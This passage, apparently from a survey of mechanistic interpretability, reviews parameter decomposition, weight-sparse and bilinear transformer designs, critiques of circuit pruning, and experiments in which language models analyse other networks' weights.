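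Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, the weights between them could still be hard to interpret. "IN" and "utions" are ordinary vocabulary entries with no hidden meanings, yet the largest weight from one to the other was interference. If neurons were clear, researchers would not need to find better features, but they would still have to work out which of the weights between neurons the model uses.

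## Splitting weight matrices into simple parts

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts and estimates which parts the model needs on each input. Researchers developed it because neurons and heads may not be the model's real units. The method only divides up the weights that the model already has, whereas a transcoder is a separate, much wider network that may reach the same output in another way.

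*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that the sky is blue. Neurons in several layers may help store this fact, but Braun and colleagues expect it to correspond to a single direction when all the model's weights are written as one long vector. Changing the weights along this direction would change the output on text that uses the fact, while removing this part of the weights would have no effect on other text.

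Braun and colleagues wanted to split the weights into parts that added up to the original, with each part as simple as possible and as few parts as possible needed for any one input. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most for an input, and trained those few to reproduce the output by themselves. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, one of which computed more functions than it had neurons. However, each part was as large as the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times as much memory. The results were also sensitive to the training settings.

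Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the approach cheaper by splitting each matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. For a 768 by 768 matrix, describing a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, compared with almost 590,000 for the full matrix. Singular value decomposition, which Merullo and colleagues used to find communication channels, gives pieces of the same form, but they are always at right angles to each other, and a 768 by 768 matrix has at most 768 of them. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces, so it can separate features in superposition, and it selects the pieces by their effect on the model's output.

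A second network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent on a given input, from 0 to 1. Weakening or removing a subcomponent with a causal importance of 0 shouldn't change the output, while one with a causal importance of 1 has to stay. During training, the method checks these estimates by weakening the supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts.

### Recovering an induction head

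Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried stochastic decomposition on a circuit they already understood. They trained a two-layer attention-only model, with one head per layer, on sequences of random tokens. In each sequence, a special token appeared once at a random position and again at the end, and the model had to predict the token that had followed it the first time.

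The decomposition used only one subcomponent each for the query matrices, the key matrices and the first layer's value matrix. These subcomponents had high causal importance almost exclusively where the induction algorithm uses them. In the second layer, for example, the query mattered only at the last token and the key only at the token to be copied. The second layer's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, about five at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needs more because it must distinguish 128 possible tokens, which a single direction can't do.

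They also worked out how the first head finds the previous token. Its key subcomponent turns a token's vector into something that matches the position one place later. When they removed the position information from the query, attention to the previous token fell from 1.0 to 0.09.

The decomposed model's attention matched the original's almost exactly in the second layer (KL divergence 0.002) but less closely in the first (0.385). Only the last prediction counted in training, so the first layer's attention at most positions probably didn't affect the score.

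Christensen and Smith also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one direction in the first MLP layer made "golf" much less likely after "Tiger Woods plays the sport of". The model still output "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected recall of the sport from the athlete's name but not the reverse.

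### Testing every combination of removals

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach to a whole language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, tests the estimates of causal importance much more strictly.

At each token position, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

Here $g_c$ is the causal importance and $r_c$ is any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. With importance 0 it can have any strength from 0 to 1, and with importance 0.4 any strength from 0.4 to 1. The masked matrix is

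$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents leave out of the original matrix. Its importance is always 0. The masked reconstruction loss measures how far the predictions move when masked matrices replace the originals:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} D\big(f(x_b \mid W),\; f(x_b \mid W'_b)\big)$$

$B$ is the number of texts, $f$ gives the model's predictions, and $D$ is the KL divergence. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

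- **Stochastic reconstruction** is the masked loss with random values of $r_c$.
- **Adversarial reconstruction** is the same loss with values of $r_c$ that an optimiser has picked to do as much damage as possible.
- **Importance minimality** penalises causal importance, so that few subcomponents count as necessary on any input.
- **Frequency minimality** adds a penalty for subcomponents that are necessary often. One that matters on half of all tokens costs more than two that each matter on a quarter. This encourages training to split a subcomponent that serves two unrelated purposes.
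- **The remainder penalty** keeps $\Delta$ small, so that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original matrix.

A bad decomposition can pass the simpler test of removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once and checking that the output stays the same. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing either one alone would change it by 5.

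Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which we invent a separate part for every training text. Each part reproduces the model's output on its own text and counts as unimportant on all others. This decomposition would reproduce every output perfectly, but it would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing about the model from it. It no longer reproduces the outputs once parts made for other texts can be switched on, because those parts interfere.

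Random masks should expose such problems in principle, but they rarely include the most harmful combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversarial term, some masks made the predictions worse than random guessing. If a decomposition works under every combination, researchers can merge explanations of different texts, because the subcomponents that matter on either text will together still give the right output on both.

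### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model has four layers with six heads each, 67 million parameters and rotary position encoding. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile and decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each position.

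The network that estimates causal importance is itself a transformer. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain.

How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on. The last column gives the share of the original training after which the model had the same loss:

| What remains | Loss | Share of training |
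|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each subcomponent weighted by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 is substantial because most of a model's training goes into lowering the loss by the last few tenths. The subcomponents that count as important therefore capture the basics of what the model learned but miss many refinements.

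The decomposition gave better predictions than ordinary transcoders for the MLP layers with the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues also trained the transcoders on the model's final output, but those transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those that received only the original model's activations during training did about ten times more damage when their input came from other transcoders. The decomposition performed about equally well either way.

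It also avoided a common problem with transcoders, which tend to split features into narrower ones as they get larger. The number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when eight times as many were available.

### Previous-token behaviour across several heads

In layer 1 (counting from zero), head 1 looks like an ordinary previous-token head and puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend there, but less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a single pair of subcomponents, number 316 in the query matrix and number 329 in the key matrix. Each is the largest in its matrix. The first matters on 97% of tokens and the second on nearly 100%.

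The query matrix here covers all six heads, so a subcomponent's write vector has a section $u^h$ for each head $h$. When the attended token lies $n$ places back, the pair adds the following to head $h$'s attention score, before scaling:

$$(v_Q \cdot x_i)\;\big[(u_Q^h)^\top R_n\, u_K^h\big]\;(v_K \cdot x_j)$$

$R_n$ is the rotation for distance $n$. The middle factor depends only on the weights, so one can calculate it for every head and distance without any text. To tell whether the pair raises or lowers attention, the researchers also had to run the model to find out whether each subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative.

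The result was strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, in head 1 and several others. Ablation confirmed the query subcomponent's role. Removing it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

A model might spread this over several heads so that together they copy more about the previous token than one head could. Each head can move only 128 dimensions of information, and the heads' OV matrices overlap about as little as random ones. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this evidence weak.

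The same query subcomponent, 316, also works with key subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some connecting words. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, with different heads covering different distances. Studying head 1 as a unit would mix this behaviour with the previous one and miss that other heads share both.

Another query subcomponent can be active without being causally important. It activates on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs such as "seems", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because it affects attention only if an earlier token activates a matching key subcomponent. One such key subcomponent responds to "it", and another mainly to "there". This behaviour occurs mostly in two heads, so some mechanisms in the layer are less spread out than others.

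### Why six subcomponents are too few

Most prompts involve hundreds of important subcomponents. To study a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues recalculated causal importance for that prediction alone and removed the subcomponents that were now unimportant. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly the remaining subcomponents influenced each other.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. If the search only has to find a small set of subcomponents that predicts "her", it finds six, on two routes. One route carries gender information from "princess" to "lost" through the attention in layer 3. The other starts from "lost" and raises the logits of pronouns that could follow the verb. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

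The six subcomponents are enough to produce "her", but the model also needs others to suppress competing predictions. When the subcomponents outside the six can take any strength, an optimiser can push the probability of "her" below 0.0005. Repeating the search with adversarial masks gave a set of 150 subcomponents, for which the lowest probability found was 0.443.

The same objection applies to many of the circuit searches described earlier, which typically switch off everything outside a circuit in one fixed way.

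For "The prince lost", the adversarial search kept 160 subcomponents, and 95 of the 150 from the princess prompt reappeared at the same positions. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with the six subcomponents from the smaller prince circuit, the model predicted "his". The model therefore seems to default to "his" unless something signals a female subject.

### Closing an angle bracket

In the text "< u , v >", the model predicts the closing bracket after "v" with a probability of 0.547. The adversarial search kept 158 subcomponents, and attention carries the information about the opening bracket in two steps:

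1. In layer 1, the general query subcomponent 316 attends from "v" back to the opening bracket. It matches both the previous-token key and the text-boundary key there. The value subcomponents that carry the information include three that respond mainly to angle brackets.
2. In layer 2, a more specific query matches keys for opening delimiters, such as brackets and quotation marks. The output of layer 1 helps to activate this query, so this is an example of Q-composition.

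Removing the attention output subcomponents at "v" shows that both steps matter. Removing those in layer 1 lowers the probability of the closing angle bracket to 0.015. Removing those in layer 2 lowers it to 0.02 and raises the probability of a closing round bracket from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicts a closing bracket, but no longer the right kind.

MLP subcomponents in layers 2 and 3 then raise the logit of the closing angle bracket. Removing the most important subcomponent in layer 2 lowers the bracket's probability to 0.243, removing the one in layer 3 lowers it to 0.158, and removing both lowers it to 0.046.

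The easier test is also misleading for this circuit. With everything outside the circuit turned off, removing the layer 1 attention outputs leaves the probability of the closing bracket at almost 1. In the original model, the same removal lowers that probability to almost 0. Adversarial masks correctly predict this drop, giving a probability of 0.021.

Even so, the circuit does not yet describe an algorithm, because the connections show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on this prompt, but not what function the MLP neurons compute from their inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how subcomponents interact at the neurons.

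### Editing a subcomponent by hand

If a subcomponent has one clear function, changing its weights should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons such as ":)". In layer 2, they found an MLP subcomponent that activates on the first character of an emoticon but hardly on the same character elsewhere. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with a multiple of the unembedding vector for "o", adjusting the sign. The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as ":o", a surprised face.

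They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank change to a matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did but changed predictions elsewhere more. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The researchers chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The experiment confirms their reading of this subcomponent, but it doesn't show that hand editing is competitive when training data are available.

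### How much robustness is enough?

The decomposition withstands a weak search for harmful masks but not a strong one. The table shows how far the predictions move from the original model's as the optimiser takes more steps:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At a divergence of 25 nats, the masked model typically assigns about 70 billion times less probability than the original does to the tokens the original would produce. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents strongly affect the output.

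Bushnaq and colleagues reply that perfect robustness would be the wrong goal. In superposition, unused mechanisms each add a little noise, which normally averages out. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a logit at random. Their total is typically around 0.3 in either direction. An optimiser that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 5, although no single subcomponent does anything important.

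They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that researchers would realistically perform, but say they have no fully satisfying answer. Their evaluation limits the problem by using the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in any one text. Noise alone therefore does not easily explain the collapse at 160 steps, and they expect better training could make decompositions considerably more robust.

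The method also finds different subcomponents when started from a different random seed. Matching each direction with its closest counterpart in another run gave an average cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for features from ordinary single-layer transcoders. The researchers point out that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, in which case each run would find only one of them.

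Researchers disagree about how ready the method is for larger models. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, say scaling it up is risky because it requires so much computation. They decompose only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leave the rest to one large catch-all component. This let them extract the part of a four-layer model that handles CSS, the language for styling web pages.

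### Tying weights to activations

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine the right decomposition, because one can split a matrix in many ways. They use the model's activations to narrow the choice. As in a sparse autoencoder, an encoder represents each residual stream vector by a few active features. Each feature also switches one weight component on or off, so the matrix's output becomes

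$$\hat{y} = \sum_c g_c\, (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

where $g_c$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training requires the features to reconstruct the residual stream and $\hat{y}$ to match the matrix's real output, $Wx$. Because this compares outputs at the matrix itself, the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models, with an average of 32 components active per token. They gave a language model four texts that activate a component and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

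| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation-grounded decomposition | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Transcoder for a single matrix | 54% | 29% | 60% |
| Adversarial decomposition | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Adversarial decomposition, also trained on the matrix's output | 43% | 25% | 24% |

In the two larger models, the adversarial method's components were close to chance. Ignoring low values of causal importance, which had helped Bushnaq and colleagues, did not change this.

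Cao and colleagues also removed the components with the strongest effect on a chosen feature and measured how much that feature changed relative to others. In Qwen-3-8B, their components were 6.7 times as selective as random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. In Gemma-2-2B, the transcoder was the most selective, so grounding components in activations did not always give the best selectivity.

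The comparison shows which components are easier to interpret and edit, but not which are more faithful. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that components add up to the original matrix and that unimportant ones be removable in any combination, because imposing these requirements gave mixed or worse results. Without them, the method is closer to a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues show is a special case of their method. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that their own method usually needs extensive tuning for each new model, which could explain part of the gap.

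### The name circuit again

Cao and colleagues then decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for the circuit that picks the right name. To find connections, they scored pairs of components by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_2\, g_1 (v_1 \cdot x)\big]\;(u_1 \cdot v_2)$$

The first factor is the average activation of component 1 over tokens where both components are active, which leaves out interference between components that are never active together. The second is a virtual weight between what component 1 writes and what component 2 reads.

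The strongest connections matched much of the known circuit. One output component of duplicate-token head 3.0 responds to repeated names, and an output component of induction head 5.5 is involved in induction. Both were among the main inputs to two value components of S-inhibition head 8.6, which respond more strongly to a name when it is repeated. The outputs of head 8.6 feed the queries of the name movers and negative name movers.

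Cao and colleagues confirmed part of this by editing the weights. When they removed one query component and one key component from head 8.6, its attention to the repeated name largely disappeared. Removing a similar pair from head 5.5 suppressed its induction pattern.

Some components are too coarse to explain the model's answer. The induction head has a single component for "a token that follows a name", but the circuit has to distinguish the token after "John" from the token after "Mary". Several other components behave so similarly that the researchers only partly understand how they differ. Training used no labels from the circuit, but the researchers knew from earlier work which heads to examine and what to look for, so the result doesn't show that the method could have found the circuit without that knowledge.

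## Training models with mostly zero weights

The methods described so far look for a readable description of a model that has already been trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the model itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

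The zeros also give the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning they lack in ordinary (dense) models. Rotating the residual stream of a dense transformer changes nearly every weight but leaves the outputs the same. Such a rotation would turn most of a sparse model's zeros into other numbers, so the constraint rules out almost all rotations.

Most of the models are trained on Python code and have 8 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and attention heads of 16 dimensions. After every training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again. Training starts with all weights in use and reduces their number over the first half of the run, until about one in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A milder limit on activations keeps about a quarter of them nonzero.

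Gao and colleagues added one dense part to the model, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. It supplies bigram statistics, much as the direct path does in a one-layer model, so the sparse weights don't have to store them.

### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it. A node is a neuron, one coordinate (or "channel") of a head's queries, keys or values, or one channel of the residual stream where a layer reads or writes it. Nodes are connected by the nonzero weights between them.

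The search leaves the model's weights alone and learns a number $\tau_i$ for each node, which decides whether the node stays:

$$x_i \;\to\; m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i, \qquad m_i = 1 \text{ if } \tau_i > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. Since $m_i$ jumps from 0 to 1, it has no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

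Gao and colleagues then compared sparse and dense models that predict ordinary code about equally well. At any given task loss, the circuits in the sparse model had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in the dense model. Removing only a circuit's few nodes from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

### Closing a string

Python accepts either single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. In code such as `print("hello`, the tokenizer treats the round bracket and the opening mark as one token. The sparse model chooses the closing mark as follows, counting layers from zero:

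1. Neurons 2790 and 863 in the MLP of layer 0 read channels 205 and 207 of the residual stream, which carry information from the token embeddings. One neuron detects double marks and the other single marks.
2. The neurons write to two more channels. Channel 985 becomes positive at either kind of opening mark. Channel 460 becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
3. Head 82 in layer 10 uses channel 985 for its key and channel 460 for its value. Its query is a positive constant, so from any later position it attends to the opening mark.
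4. The head writes the value it finds there to channel 83, and the model uses this to predict the matching mark.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Six connections belong to the MLP layer, and the head has one each for its key, its value and its output. Gao and colleagues tested whether the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all kinds of training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero.

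The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that this task uses. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task. However, only some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning across all the training text.

### Counting brackets

Their account of how another model closes lists is less complete. The model has to predict "]" at the end of a flat list and "]]" at the end of a nested one. A value channel of head 125 in layer 2 detects opening brackets. The head attends equally to all earlier tokens, so it writes the average of this detector to channel 1249, where a larger value indicates deeper nesting. Head 80 in layer 4 uses channel 1249 for its query and attends to nothing if the value is below a threshold. Above the threshold, the head writes to channel 1079,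 which promotes "]]".

Gao and colleagues got this simple description by merging some parts that seemed redundant and leaving out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. The six channels they describe have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

The description nevertheless predicts how the full model fails. The average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. As this predicts, the model mistakes long nested lists for flat ones. An unmatched bracket in a comment above a flat list has the opposite effect, also as predicted, and the model outputs "]]". Gao and colleagues found that dense models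 of similar ability also fail on long lists.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token `set()`, and a later head matches that name to retrieve `set()`. This is K-composition, as in an induction head, although nobody designed the task to produce it.

### What sparsity costs

With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero ones makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives smaller circuits and better predictions, because there are more places to put those weights and each neuron has fewer connections. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists unstable training as another limitation.

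Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to catch up with dense ones even on specialised hardware. They hope to build readable models up to about the ability of GPT-3 and to look for the same mechanisms in larger dense models.

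They also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewarded good predictions from computations that started in one model, crossed a bridge and finished in the other. They then gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat `return True` as `while True`, had a weaker effect. The quotation mark edit shows that the quote-type channel corresponds to a direction the dense model uses, but it doesn't test whether the two models compute it in the same way.

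### Drori's replication

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple English stories and mostly reproduced Gao and colleagues' main result. Circuits were smaller than in a dense model on two tasks, and on a third in two of the three sparse models. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then found four signs that the pruning method can create mechanisms the model doesn't use:

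- **Nonsense tasks.** Drori searched for a circuit that predicts "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head attends strongly to the name in order to choose the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attends equally to every token, and works only because the remaining value channels respond to little besides names.
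- **Changed roles.** One node responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.
- **Different behaviour on new prompts.** The last test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned on sentences that pair a male and a female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. With two names of the same gender, this shortcut always fails. The full model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that was almost always wrong.

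Normalisation explains part of the problem. As in self-repair, it amplifies what remains when other nodes are removed, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scaling doesn't fully solve the problem.

Drori replaced removed nodes with zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful but would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. One commenter on the post reported that zeros had usually given larger circuits in their own experiments. Another, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, recommended letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, as in the previous section.

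Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but doesn't claim that sparse training is. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. The bracket circuit has better support than most because it correctly predicted mistakes that the unpruned model makes. A small circuit with a low task loss is much weaker evidence if it hasn't been tested further.

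### Reading weights without pruning

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the pruning step by studying one weight at a time. They set the weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short Python function that predicts where the weight matters. They then test the function on new text by restoring the weight only at the positions the function selects. This must undo at least 75% of the effect of zeroing the weight, and restoring the weight only at the other positions must undo at most 25%. The function must also select no more than half of all positions.

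They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models and repeated the test on ten pieces of text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters only at the words "import" and "from". In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and different ones matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much easier to describe. But most nonzero weights still have no reliable description, and the functions used to describe them show when a weight matters, not what it computes. These functions also can't easily express conditions such as "inside an open string", so some of the failures to describe a weight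 may come from the test.

### Making a dense model sparse

Adding the zeros after ordinary training could avoid much of the compute needed to train a sparse model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each matrix of a trained model as a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. As in parameter decomposition, each unit reads from one direction and writes to one direction, but here both directions have only a few nonzero coordinates.

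Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small in this way and compared the result with a model trained sparsely from the start. Each model had 26.8 million nonzero weights. After brief further training, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, and the sparsely trained model had a loss of 3.45. The converted model needed 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting GPT-2's original training, while the sparsely trained model needed 2.9 billion. The two models' circuits were about equally good on two tasks. On two others, including the name task, removing the circuit from the sparsely trained model barely hurt its performance, so the search had missed the mechanism. The comparison is weak evidence about Gao and colleagues' best models, because about a third of the weights were nonzero and Yan and colleagues had switched off the limit on activations.

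Other results vary with what researchers make sparse and how they measure it. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduced the number of tokens that heads attend to without raising the loss, and found circuits with far fewer heads and connections. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) removed weights from trained image transformers. With normalisation held fixed, as Drori recommends, the circuits were slightly larger than in the dense model.

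### Layers that suit analysis

A different approach keeps the weights dense and changes the MLP layer's nonlinear function, which is what stops path expansion. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study a layer that multiplies two linear functions of its input, number by number:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = P\big[(Wx) \odot (Vx)\big]$$

Unlike ReLU, a product can be multiplied out. The layer's output along any direction $u$ is a sum over pairs of input coordinates, which a symmetric matrix $Q$ describes exactly. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ then split the output into separate terms:

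$$u^\top \text{MLP}(x) = x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot x)^2$$

In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found an output feature that promotes words such as "good" after "not", when the input features had been promoting negative words. Its matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Suppose $s$ measures the negative sentiment and $n$ the negation, and the two eigenvectors read their sum and their difference. With equal and opposite eigenvalues, the output is

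$$\lambda (s+n)^2 - \lambda (s-n)^2 = 4\lambda\, s\, n$$

which is zero unless both are present. In the real model, these two terms alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 counting only the cases where the feature was active.

Bilinear layers reduce training efficiency far less than sparse weights do. Pearce and colleagues found that they perform as well as standard layers given the same training time, and slightly worse given the same amount of data. But bilinear layers don't remove superposition. In deep models, researchers still need a sparse autoencoder to find meaningful output directions, and the eigenvectors have to be at right angles to each other, even though the model's own features may not be.

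*Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026) also changes the attention heads. A sigmoid function limits every value channel to between 0 and 1, so that it can act as a detector for some property, and the MLP units compute logical operations such as "A and B" or "A but not B". In models with 125 million parameters, 44–62% of the value channels became selective detectors, and the models performed about as well as an ordinary model. When one of them completed "it was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", the units responsible combined a detector for superlatives with one for negation. Oskin trained each design only once, and in the combined model the value channels in the early layers stopped responding to the text.

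## Language models that read the weights of other networks

In most of the work so far, a person decided which matrices to multiply and what the result meant. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that a general-purpose language model can do part of this job. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of several small neural networks and asked in plain language what the networks did.

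The experiments tested two rather different abilities. For the smallest networks, Astra received the weights in its prompt and had no tools. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that for the transformers, Astra wrote Python code to analyse the weights, much as a human researcher would.

Astra, working without tools, named the game that each of four networks had learned to play and the shape that each of three image generators drew. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a skilled person could do the same. Each input to the game networks stands for one square of a grid and has a label such as "agent" or "moving objects". Three lines of Python can calculate how strongly a network reads each square. In the Breakout network, the strongest squares for the "agent" label form a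 line along the bottom, where the player's paddle moves.

The transformers' weights provide much less information. Takehi and colleagues used three language models with 7.2 million parameters, which read text one character at a time. One was trained on Python code, one on English, and one on romaji, which is Japanese written in Latin letters. Astra received only the four middle layers. Without the embedding and unembedding matrices, it could not build token tables or tell which character was which. In all three models, it still listed exactly the copying heads that the researchers had measured, and it named the training language in both attempts on each model.

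In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers the copying heads the strongest part of this experiment because the researchers could check the answer against measurements. Maier also notes that Astra used Elhage and colleagues' published method for finding such heads.

### Finding induction heads without the embeddings

Later the same month, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and mostly new networks. Takehi and colleagues had made one to four attempts at most tasks and stated no grading rules. Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before the first call to Claude, and ran the transformer experiment five times on each of three transformers, which had four layers of six heads each.

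To find the right answers, Kundu ran the complete models on repeated random characters and gave each head an induction score, similar to Olsson and colleagues' prefix-matching score. When all characters were equally likely, no head in the romaji or English model reached the threshold of 0.3, so Kundu instead sampled characters at their frequencies in the training text. Each model then had one head above the threshold, in its last layer, with scores of 0.52 for Python, 0.36 for romaji and 0.57 for English.

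Claude could run any calculation on the weight matrices but could not pass an input through the network or any part of it. Kundu checked the transcripts and found no violations. The prompt suggested no method, yet Claude took the same approach in all 15 runs:

1. It multiplied each head's matrices to get $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, often after folding in the normalisation, and examined their spectra.
2. It separated the directions in the residual stream that carry tokens from those that carry positions.
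3. It worked out where heads in the first layer look. A head that attends by position has a QK product that acts like a rotation on the position directions, and the angle depends on how far back the head looks.
4. It calculated composition scores between earlier and later heads, and compared them with the scores of random matrices.
5. It tested whether later heads match the current token against a token that an earlier head has copied from one place back.

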